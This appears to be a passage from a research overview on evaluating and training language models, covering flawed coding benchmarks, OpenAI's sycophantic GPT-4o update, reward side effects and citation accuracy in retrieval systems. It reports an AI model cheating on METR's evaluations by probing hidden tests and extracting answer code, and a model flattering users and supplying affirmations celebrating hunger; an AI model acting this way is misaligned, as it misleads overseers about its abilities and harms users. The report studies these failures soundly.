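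The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. One person made all the pytest decisions, so individual strictness may account for some of that gap. METR also stresses that each model had a single attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after feedback. It does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code.

The newest model in METR's study dates from September 2025. Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark, which also measures whether maintainers would merge a patch, covers later models. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a second-hand account, reports a best score of 13.4% on the benchmark's hardest subset, by Claude Opus 4.8. The benchmark's tasks are too different from METR's to show whether the gap has narrowed.

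Evidence from real projects is mixed. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites studies in which maintainers accepted agents' pull requests less often than human ones. But *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined 37,623 pull requests and found that projects later reversed changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as changes by humans. Merging is also an imperfect measure of quality. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), only 18 of 30 merged agent fixes for slow or inefficient code delivered the promised improvement, and nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse.

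### Tests that reject correct code

A test can also fail a good patch. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. The 59.4% rate cannot be applied to the rest of the benchmark because OpenAI chose the 138 problems that models struggled with.

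In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they required a particular implementation. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that weren't in the description. One problem describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two others that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

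METR found much less evidence than OpenAI of tests rejecting valid patches. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. METR's sample was small and not random, while OpenAI looked where bad tests were most likely. If METR's figure is too low, its 24-point gap is somewhat too large, because it counted every failed patch as unmergeable. That would not change its finding that maintainers rejected about half of the patches that passed.

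Flawed tests also reward memorization, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply a required name that the issue never mentioned. OpenAI found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks, which shows that the models had been trained on this material. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled the required parameter from the software's release history.

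OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after a second audit suggested that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken. Some had tests that were too strict, and others had tests that covered too little, so incomplete fixes could pass.

The same faults can damage training, because RL would penalize a correct patch that fails a narrow test. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that filtering out tasks with unclear instructions or poorly matched tests improved RL results for a Qwen model.

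### When the model cheats

A model can also pass tests by cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using methods that the task forbids. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

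The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data. The highest figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Other evidence led METR to believe that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

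### Measuring maintainability

Maintainers have to predict whether a patch will cause trouble later. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this directly. They deleted the contents of functions in existing projects, had an agent rewrite them, and kept only the rewrites that passed tests of the original behaviour. The agent then attempted a further task twice, once starting from its own rewrite and once from the human original.

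In 12 of the 16 combinations of four models and four benchmarks, agents solved fewer follow-on tasks when they built on agent code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Agents did better with agent code in three combinations and equally well in one. Each task ran only once per condition, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Standard measures of code complexity did not predict which follow-on tasks would fail. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how the code checked inputs or handled errors, for example by returning an empty value where the human version would have raised an error. An LLM judge traced only about a fifth of the failures it examined to such changes. Some of these failures may be weak evidence of poor maintainability, because the final tests come from the project's own history and could assume the human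 version's behaviour.

### Training on quality as well as tests

Ordinary test rewards give a clean patch and a messy one the same score if both pass. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, addressed this problem while training Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 models. They used GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. If four of eight patches pass, the average reward is 0.5, so every passing patch gets an advantage of +0.5 and every failing one gets −0.5.

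Their method adds a second model as a grader, which inspects the project and ranks the passing patches. It scores the following:

- whether the approach suits the problem (30% of the weight)
- the precision of the implementation (25%)
- the absence of unnecessary changes (20%)
- the absence of side effects (15%)
- consistency with the existing code (10%)

The ranking gives each passing patch a multiplier. Suppose four patches get 1, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.2. The algorithm applies these multipliers and scales the results up so that they still total 2, which gives advantages of about 0.68, 0.61, 0.58 and 0.14. Failing patches stay at −0.5, so being tidy doesn't help a patch that doesn't work. The grader also checks for leaked solutions, which get no reward.

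Without the scaling, penalties outweighed rewards and training became unstable. After 28 training steps, the version without scaling solved 56.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs, compared with 62.2% for the full method.

A model trained on tests alone scored 50.2% at the same point. Much of that 12-point difference comes from a late drop in the test-only run, which had scored 58.5% eight training steps earlier. Still, adding quality to the reward did not lower the model's success on the tests, and the model finished tasks in fewer steps.

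Dong and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 do a blind comparison of the quality of the two models' work on 30 tasks. Among patches that passed the tests, those from the quality-trained model had an average win rate of 69.8%. But the judge used the same five criteria as the training grader, and no human maintainer checked its decisions. The result shows that the model got better at meeting those criteria, but maintainers might not agree that the code improved. There is also no separate criterion for documentation or new tests, which were missing from most of the patches METR reviewed in 2025.

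## User ratings as a training signal: OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

An alternative to using an LLM judge is to ask users. ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and in an April 2025 update OpenAI added these ratings to the rewards used to train GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. A sycophantic answer can be fluent, warm and well organised but leave out something the user needed to hear.

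### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff monitored early use over the weekend and had decided by Sunday that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each conversation. On Monday, April 28, they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

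OpenAI found that, besides complimenting users excessively, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case that Bloomberg reported, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it provided.

### How ratings can outweigh other rewards

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals. They measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns.

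The April update combined several changes, tested separately, that OpenAI meant to improve the use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data, among other things. One was the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

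OpenAI does not say what the primary signal was or how much weight it had, but an invented example shows how two changes that each look safe alone could together reward flattery. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. The primary signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the reward, the frank answer still scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. Another team separately tests a different signal, also weighted at 20%, that gives the two answers the same scores as user ratings do, so the totals are the same. When the developers combine the changes, the new signals make up 40% of the reward, and the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68.

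Another weakness of ratings is that users often give them before they see a response's consequences. A user may click thumbs-up on praise for a business plan and lose money on it six months later. In its first post about the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It still considers ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

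### The checks before launch

The update went through four kinds of checks. The first was offline evaluation, in which OpenAI runs a model on prepared sets of prompts to test its mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. The results were generally good, but none of the pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the launch process.

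Next, in-house experts spent time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, while others were more concerned about a change in tone and style. None of them explicitly identified sycophancy as a problem.

Safety evaluations could have blocked the launch, but they mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users, so they were poorly suited to detecting bad advice given to ordinary users.

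Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing the results with those of the existing one. The users seemed to like it. However, this kind of test relies partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same data OpenAI had just added to the training reward. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well on both the training reward and the test.

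OpenAI then had to choose between good metrics and a few testers' impressions. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". The testers' doubts look more decisive in hindsight than they could have at the time. They had said the model felt "slightly off", which does not identify a fault, and OpenAI does not say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine.

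### Do people rate flattery more highly?

OpenAI gave no figures for its claim that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested the idea in two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants in total (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025).

In the first experiment, 804 people imagined they had written a Reddit post about a personal conflict. The researchers chose four posts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had defended the writer. Each participant read either GPT-4o's defence or a version rewritten to agree with Reddit. In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

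| Effect of the sycophantic answers | Hypothetical conflict | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the model again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

Rated quality differed by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Even a small difference is enough for RL to push a model towards flattery if it is consistent. Participants also described the sycophantic model as objective or fair about as often as the critical one, so they probably would not have corrected for the flattery in their ratings.

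The main weakness of both experiments is what they compared flattery with. In the second, the alternative was a model told to treat the participant's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The conflicts were ambiguous by design, so this criticism may often have been unfair, and some participants may have rated it lower for that reason. The first experiment is better in this respect because its critical answer matched Reddit's verdict. But neither experiment included a balanced answer, so they don't show how flattery would compare with tactful honesty. The researchers also asked participants for ratings, whereas ChatGPT users choose whether to give them.

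### How much the ratings contributed

The experiments make OpenAI's explanation plausible, but they don't show how much of the change in GPT-4o came from the ratings. OpenAI described its account as an early assessment. The direct test would be to train the same update with and without the rating signal, but neither of OpenAI's posts reports one. ChatGPT's memory feature may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

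GPT-4o was already sycophantic before April, so the new reward could have strengthened the tendency but did not create it. Cheng and colleagues took the defences in their first experiment from a November 2024 version of the model. They also tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

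Studies of open models also suggest that sycophancy starts early in training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The table compares the models' sycophancy scores after fine-tuning on example answers with their scores after the next stage, training on preferences. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

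| Model | Abandons a correct answer under pressure | Agrees with the user's opinion | Flatters or avoids challenging the user in advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4% → 48.0% | 91.8% → 91.8% | 76.6% → 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 60.5% → 63.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 83.9% → 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9% → 45.1% | 84.8% → 92.0% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose more, from 81.8% to 93.5%, in a later round of RL that Yang and colleagues describe as using verifiable rewards. They conclude that developers should look for the causes of sycophancy in pretraining and fine-tuning data as well as in people's preferences.

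*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 versions of models from five families and reaches a more mixed conclusion. Every model with only pretraining already deferred to claims in the prompt. But these models seldom dropped an answer when the user objected, while every model with later training did. This conflicts with the results of Yang and colleagues, in which pretrained models abandoned between 59% and 78% of their correct answers under pressure. Pretrained models are not built for conversation, so the result may depend heavily on the prompts researchers use and the responses they discard.

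These findings don't rule out OpenAI's explanation. The open models are small, and neither study tested a reward based on live user ratings. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) also found that RL can make some forms of sycophancy worse. As a 52-billion-parameter assistant was trained with RL against a model of human preferences, its feedback and its answers to questions became more sycophantic, but its tendency to repeat users' mistakes showed no clear trend. User ratings probably did make GPT-4o more sycophantic, but how much is unknown.

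### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI's two posts promised a long list of changes. The main ones were to:

- add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process
- block launches over problems such as hallucination, deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some updates early
- give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction when using feedback
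- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations
- let users choose among several default personalities

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, gives the clearest evidence of follow-through. OpenAI had scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward. On a fixed set of test conversations, where a lower score is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the faster GPT-5 model 0.052 and the reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests of the faster model, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

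OpenAI made these measurements itself. The baseline was the GPT-4o model in use after the rollback, so they do not show how bad the April version was. The sycophancy score is another proxy, and a model could lower it by disagreeing with users who are right, unless other rewards discouraged that. Still, the A/B test improved on April's because it measured sycophancy in a random sample of real answers instead of relying on whether users liked them.

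OpenAI later tested for related risks, adding test sets for emotional reliance and mental health in October 2025. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes tests in which simulated users hold long conversations on these subjects and every reply is checked, not just the last. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on the self-harm test. OpenAI released it anyway because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would keep monitoring. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to results from live use than to a warning from another test, but this time it was looking for harmful responses in live use and disclosed the conflicting result at launch.

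There is less evidence about whether flattery alone could now stop a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that can block even internal use of a model, but OpenAI introduced them as part of its response to Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

### A personality reward that spread goblins

ChatGPT's personality options caused a different problem. One option, Nerdy, told ChatGPT to be playful and to undercut pretension. During training, a reward for this style also favoured metaphors about goblins and gremlins, which OpenAI had not intended. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's investigation.

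After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal habits and found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time. The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and staff noticed that it was concentrated in the Nerdy personality. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

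To find the cause, OpenAI compared RL outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. This is more direct evidence than OpenAI gave for the effect of user ratings in April 2025, because it compares the reward's scores for the two kinds of output. It does not show how much higher those scores were, and OpenAI does not report a training run with only that reward removed.

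OpenAI applied the reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but as goblin mentions increased there, they rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without it. RL changes parameters that the model uses for every response, so a habit learned under one instruction can appear under others. OpenAI found that the habit could also spread through fine-tuning, because developers reuse some of a model's outputs as training examples, and a model trained on examples full of goblins becomes more likely to mention them. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further checks found similar habits involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

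A grader that reads one answer at a time would probably miss this kind of repetition, because a single goblin metaphor can be charming. Users can notice the pattern because they compare many answers over weeks of conversation.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did even though it never had a Nerdy setting. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to instructing the model to avoid mentioning goblins.

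## Answers tied to retrieved sources

A user may give an answer a thumbs-up without checking any of its claims. Grounding gives the user, or a program, sources to check those claims against. The usual method is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a system searches a collection of documents and gives the model relevant passages to write from. The model then relies less on what it learned in training, which may be wrong or out of date.

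### From question to cited answer

Suppose someone asks whether coffee raises blood pressure. A full RAG system answers in five steps:

1. *Indexing.* Before anyone asks a question, developers cut the documents into short passages. A small model converts each passage into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. *Retrieval.* The system converts the question in the same way and finds the passages whose embeddings are closest. This is fast but crude, and a passage about coffee and heart rate may come out as close as one about blood pressure.
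3. *Reranking.* A slower model reads the question together with each candidate passage and scores its relevance. Only the best few go forward.
4. *Writing.* The language model receives the question and the numbered passages, and writes an answer that cites a passage number after each claim.
5. *Checking.* A model or a person compares each claim with the passage cited for it and corrects any mismatch.

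The simplest systems leave out reranking and checking.

### Three ways a citation can fail

A citation is useful only if the source exists, supports the claim and is reliable. For example, an answer about coffee and blood pressure might cite a journal article that doesn't exist. It might cite a real, careful article that only measured heart rate. Or it might accurately report the claims of a company that sells decaffeinated coffee, which has a financial reason to overstate the risks of caffeine.

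RAG is best at ensuring that cited sources exist, because a citation number that points to a stored passage can't point to an invented one. That protection disappears if the model writes the web address itself. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* found that AI search tools fabricated links and cited copies of articles instead of the originals.

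The better a model reads a retrieved passage, the more likely the passage is to support its answer. But the answer's reliability depends mostly on what is in the source collection, since checking an answer against a passage cannot reveal that the passage is wrong.

### How OpenScholar works

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a RAG system that answers questions about scientific literature. The system's document store contains 45 million open-access papers, split into about 234 million passages of 250 words, each with the paper's title attached. The experiments used an earlier version of the store, which only included papers up to January 2023.

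For each question, OpenScholar fetches the 100 nearest passages from the store. It adds papers from a keyword search of Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and from a web search limited to academic sites. The reranker then picks the best ten passages for questions that need several papers, and takes no more than three from any one paper. It also gives some weight to citation counts, which are the system's closest thing to a test of reliability but measure attention more than correctness. Experts who reviewed the answers complained that some suggested papers were outdated or less relevant than the main work in the field.

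The model writes a first draft, then up to three comments on it. For example, it might comment that the draft only includes results from one type of task. If something is missing, the model also writes a new search query, and the system retrieves more passages. The model then revises the draft to address each comment in turn.

In the citation check, the same model searches the finished answer for scientific claims that need support and adds missing citations. This check is fairly weak because the model is reviewing its own work. It also looks for a source after writing the claim, so it may cite a passage that is on the same subject but doesn't support it.

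Asai and colleagues also used the whole process to generate training examples for OpenScholar-8B, a small model with eight billion parameters. Other models, such as GPT-4o, can run the same process without extra training.

### Results against models without retrieval

The benchmark ScholarQABench includes 100 computer science questions from experts. For each question, other experts listed the key ingredients of a good answer, 4.4 on average. An LLM judge scored the answers. Those ingredients made up 60% of the correctness score, and general criteria such as length, expertise and citations made up the rest.

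The benchmark measures citation accuracy in two ways. *Citation recall* is the share of statements needing a citation that have one which supports them. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their statement and are necessary. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an answer has ten statements that need support and six have it, recall is 60%. If the answer has 12 citations and six pass the test, precision is 50%. F1 is then about 55%.

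| System | Correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 45.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o with retrieved passages | 52.4 | 31.1 |
| GPT-4o with the full OpenScholar process | 57.7 | 39.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 41.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved passages | 46.7 | 26.1 |
| OpenScholar-8B | 51.1 | 47.9 |
| PaperQA2, another literature-review system | 45.6 | 48.0 |

More than half of GPT-4o's improvement in correctness comes from just giving it the passages. Part of that improvement may come from the general criteria, which reward citations directly. PaperQA2 matched OpenScholar-8B on citations but scored lower on correctness, so good citations do not guarantee a complete answer.

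Researchers asked models without retrieval to list the titles of the papers they were using, then checked whether those papers existed. GPT-4o had invented 78.7% of its references in computer science and 94.8% in biomedicine. Llama 3.1 8B had invented 92.1% and 97.6%, while OpenScholar-8B, which uses retrieval, invented none.

That zero is almost guaranteed because OpenScholar is designed to cite passages it has already retrieved. GPT-4o had no search tool in this test, so its results are weak evidence of how a current assistant with web access would perform.

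Supporting the claims was much harder. On the four sets of questions that needed several papers, OpenScholar-8B's citation F1 ranged from 42.8 to 56.8. Some of the shortfall comes from the metric, which checks one sentence at a time and can miss a citation in the next sentence. Asai and colleagues describe the system's citation accuracy as on par with human experts', which also suggests that the metric is strict.

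The researchers removed the steps one at a time to see which mattered. Without reranking, the citation F1 of the GPT-4o version fell from 39.5 to 22.9. Removing the feedback loop or the citation check lowered it to about 31. For OpenScholar-8B, reranking again mattered most, but removing the feedback loop slightly raised citation F1, from 47.9 to 50.2. A small model may not criticise its own draft well enough to benefit from the feedback.

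Giving a model more passages did not always help. Llama 3.1 8B without further training did better with ten passages than with five, but got worse with more than ten. OpenScholar-8B handled up to 20.

*Nature* published the peer-reviewed version of the OpenScholar paper in February 2026. Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026) reports that OpenScholar led GPT-4o by 6.1% and PaperQA2 by 5.5% in correctness. These figures match the point differences between the 8B model and those systems in the table. According to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), the institute has since built on OpenScholar with systems that search in several steps and write longer reports.

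### What the experts preferred

Sixteen scientists compared AI answers to 108 literature questions with answers written by other experts. They also scored each answer from 1 to 5 on several qualities.

| | OpenScholar with GPT-4o | OpenScholar-8B | GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer preferred | 70.0% | 50.8% | 31.9% |
| Tie | 6.8% | 12.3% | 13.8% |
| Expert answer preferred | 23.2% | 36.9% | 54.2% |
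| Coverage, compared with expert | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| Organisation, compared with expert | +0.8 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Relevance, compared with expert | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

OpenScholar's advantage was mainly in coverage. The expert authors spent an average of 56 minutes on each answer, so these results don't mean that OpenScholar can outdo a careful literature review.

The preferences are also weak evidence of whether the citations were sound. Reviewers spent about five minutes on each comparison, too little time to open many of the cited papers. In a sample of 59 written explanations, only 9% gave citations as a reason for the choice, while 29% gave coverage. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers may have paid more attention to overall writing quality than to factual correctness.

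### The EBU and BBC audit of news answers

General assistants also search the web and cite what they find. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested how well they do this with news in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists from the broadcasters graded 2,709 answers on five criteria:

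- *accuracy*, including the wording of direct quotes
- *sourcing*, or whether the cited sources supported the claims
- *opinion and fact*, or whether the answer kept them apart
- *editorialisation*, or whether the assistant added a point of view that was not in the source
- *context*, or whether a non-expert would get a complete picture that did not mislead

Journalists rated each answer on each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers and at least one issue in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant problem (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%).

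| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini has a large effect on the totals. Without it, about 34% of answers had a significant issue and 18% had a significant sourcing issue.

In one case, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini presented jokes from a satirical radio segment as fact and altered a quote from it. It linked to a real video from the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper, that contained none of the information.

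Leaving sourcing aside, assistants did worst on stories that changed quickly or depended on interpretation. Significant issues affected 47% of answers about the death toll from the Myanmar earthquake, but only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Search Engine Journal notes that several assistants still named Francis as the current pope in late May, though he had died in April. Web search should prevent such errors, but only if the assistant searches and uses what it finds. The assistants refused to answer just 17 of 3,113 questions in the wider set.

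The broadcasters have a stake in the findings, because assistants compete with them for readers and the report calls for more control over how AI companies use their work. Their journalists were also well placed to notice when their own coverage was misquoted. Each question included a request to use the participating broadcaster's sources where possible. Ordinary users would seldom make this request, and it may have led to some forced or misattributed citations.

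Assistants had improved since the BBC's first study, published in February 2025. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%.

When the EBU announced the results in *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), it said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. It was still using the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). A Polish readership institute repeated the study and presented its findings in January 2026. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, describes the findings as similar to those from other countries.

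NPR's *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a later test, for which NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot that received this question corrected the false premise, and chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time on average. AI summaries in search results did worse. The test did not cover ordinary news questions, so it cannot show whether the sourcing problems found in the EBU and BBC audit have improved.

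### Why the two sets of results are not comparable

OpenScholar's task is in some respects easier than a general assistant's. It searches a slowly changing collection of academic papers that its developers chose, and every citation points to a passage it has retrieved. A general assistant has to decide whether to search at all, choose among websites of widely varying quality, and keep up with facts that may have changed that day.

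These studies still don't show that OpenScholar cites more accurately than ChatGPT or Copilot. They used different questions, and the assistants in the audit were newer than the GPT-4o that Asai and colleagues tested. The audit also included instructions about which sources to use.

The grading differs even more. Citation F1 counts individual statements and citations, while the audit counts whole answers with a significant problem. Suppose each answer has ten citations, each with an independent 95% chance of being sound. Citation accuracy is then 95%, but the chance that all ten are sound is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A journalist who failed answers for a single bad citation would therefore fail about 40% of them. In practice, the journalists also judged how serious a fault was, so one score can't easily be converted into the other.

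A fair comparison would ask both kinds of system the same questions, give them access to the same sources, and have the same people grade the answers.

### Benchmarks of grounded answering

Giving systems the same document makes them easier to compare. FACTS Grounding (Google DeepMind, 2024) does this with 1,719 examples. It requires long answers that draw only on the supplied document and contain enough detail to satisfy the user.

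According to the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, the benchmark grades answers in two stages. Judge models first decide whether the answer properly addresses the request, then whether the document fully supports the answer. Without the first stage, a model could score well by copying out one accurate sentence. Using several judges limits the effect of any one judge's bias toward models from its own family.

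On LLM Stats' unofficial *FACTS Grounding* leaderboard, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first with 87.8%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 85.3%. These are 2025 models, so the scores are probably out of date. Google DeepMind (2025) has since revised the benchmark and made it one of four parts of a broader factuality suite, and scores on the old and new versions may not be comparable.

A high score shows that a model can stick to a document, but not that it can find a suitable one or recognise that the one it has is wrong.

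### Citations in deep-research agents

Deep-research agents run many searches, read the pages they find and write a long report with citations. Published scores for their citations vary widely. *DeepResearch Bench*, a set of 100 research tasks at doctoral level, checks whether each cited page supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on this benchmark ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a benchmark of 100 tasks taken from real use of Perplexity, agents were weakest on citation quality and factual accuracy, where the best system scored 65% and 68%.

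The same paper points out that existing benchmarks assume the cited pages can be retrieved and do not test whether they exist. If a benchmark leaves out citations whose pages fail to load, an agent with many dead links could look more accurate than it is. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) checks separately whether each link works, whether the page is relevant and whether it supports the claim. Separating relevance from support is useful because a page on the right subject can look convincing to a reader who only glances at it, even if it does not support the claim.

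Deep-research systems often divide the work among several agents, so one agent may misread a page and another may copy the error into the report. Even an accurate overall error rate does not show which agent introduced a mistake. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a way to trace such mistakes in three open-source systems. The method samples sentences from each agent's output, discards those that don't need a citation, and calculates an error rate for each agent. Developers could then fix the agent responsible instead of relying on a check of the final report.

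These checks matter more because readers rarely do their own. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that in a 2026 Reuters Institute survey, only 4% of respondents said they always or often clicked through from chatbots to the original sources, compared with 19% for search engines.

### Supported answers can still be slop

Grounding does not stop an answer from being padded or irrelevant, and padding can improve a citation score. In the earlier answer, six of ten statements had support. If the model adds ten background statements that are easy to source, 16 of 20 have support, and citation recall rises from 60% to 80%. The four unsupported statements are still there, and the reader has twice as many statements to read. A training reward based only on the share of supported statements would encourage this padding.

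Rubrics can have a similar problem. Asai and colleagues found that experts often asked for background and elaboration that the question did not strictly require. Language models are good at supplying this, and it can give them an advantage over systems that answer directly. The researchers warn that future systems could exploit this preference to raise their scores without giving better answers.

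OpenScholar's answers showed signs of padding. With GPT-4o, they were 2.4 times as long as the experts'. For 50 of the questions, the researchers had GPT-4o shorten them to about 333 words, close to the length of an expert's answer. Reviewers preferred the shortened answers to the experts' or called a tie in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the full-length answers on the whole set. The average relevance score was 4.6 for the shortened answers and 4.3 for the full-length ones, and coverage did not fall. The two averages come from different sets of questions, so the improvement may be partly due to chance. Some reviewers wanted more detail in the short versions.

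Repeatedly revising an answer in response to feedback can make it worse. While generating training data, Asai and colleagues had a language model compare each first draft with the final revision. The model chose the first draft about 20% of the time, because the revisions had over-edited the answer or made it more repetitive.

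## Training a model for factual accuracy with a three-part reward

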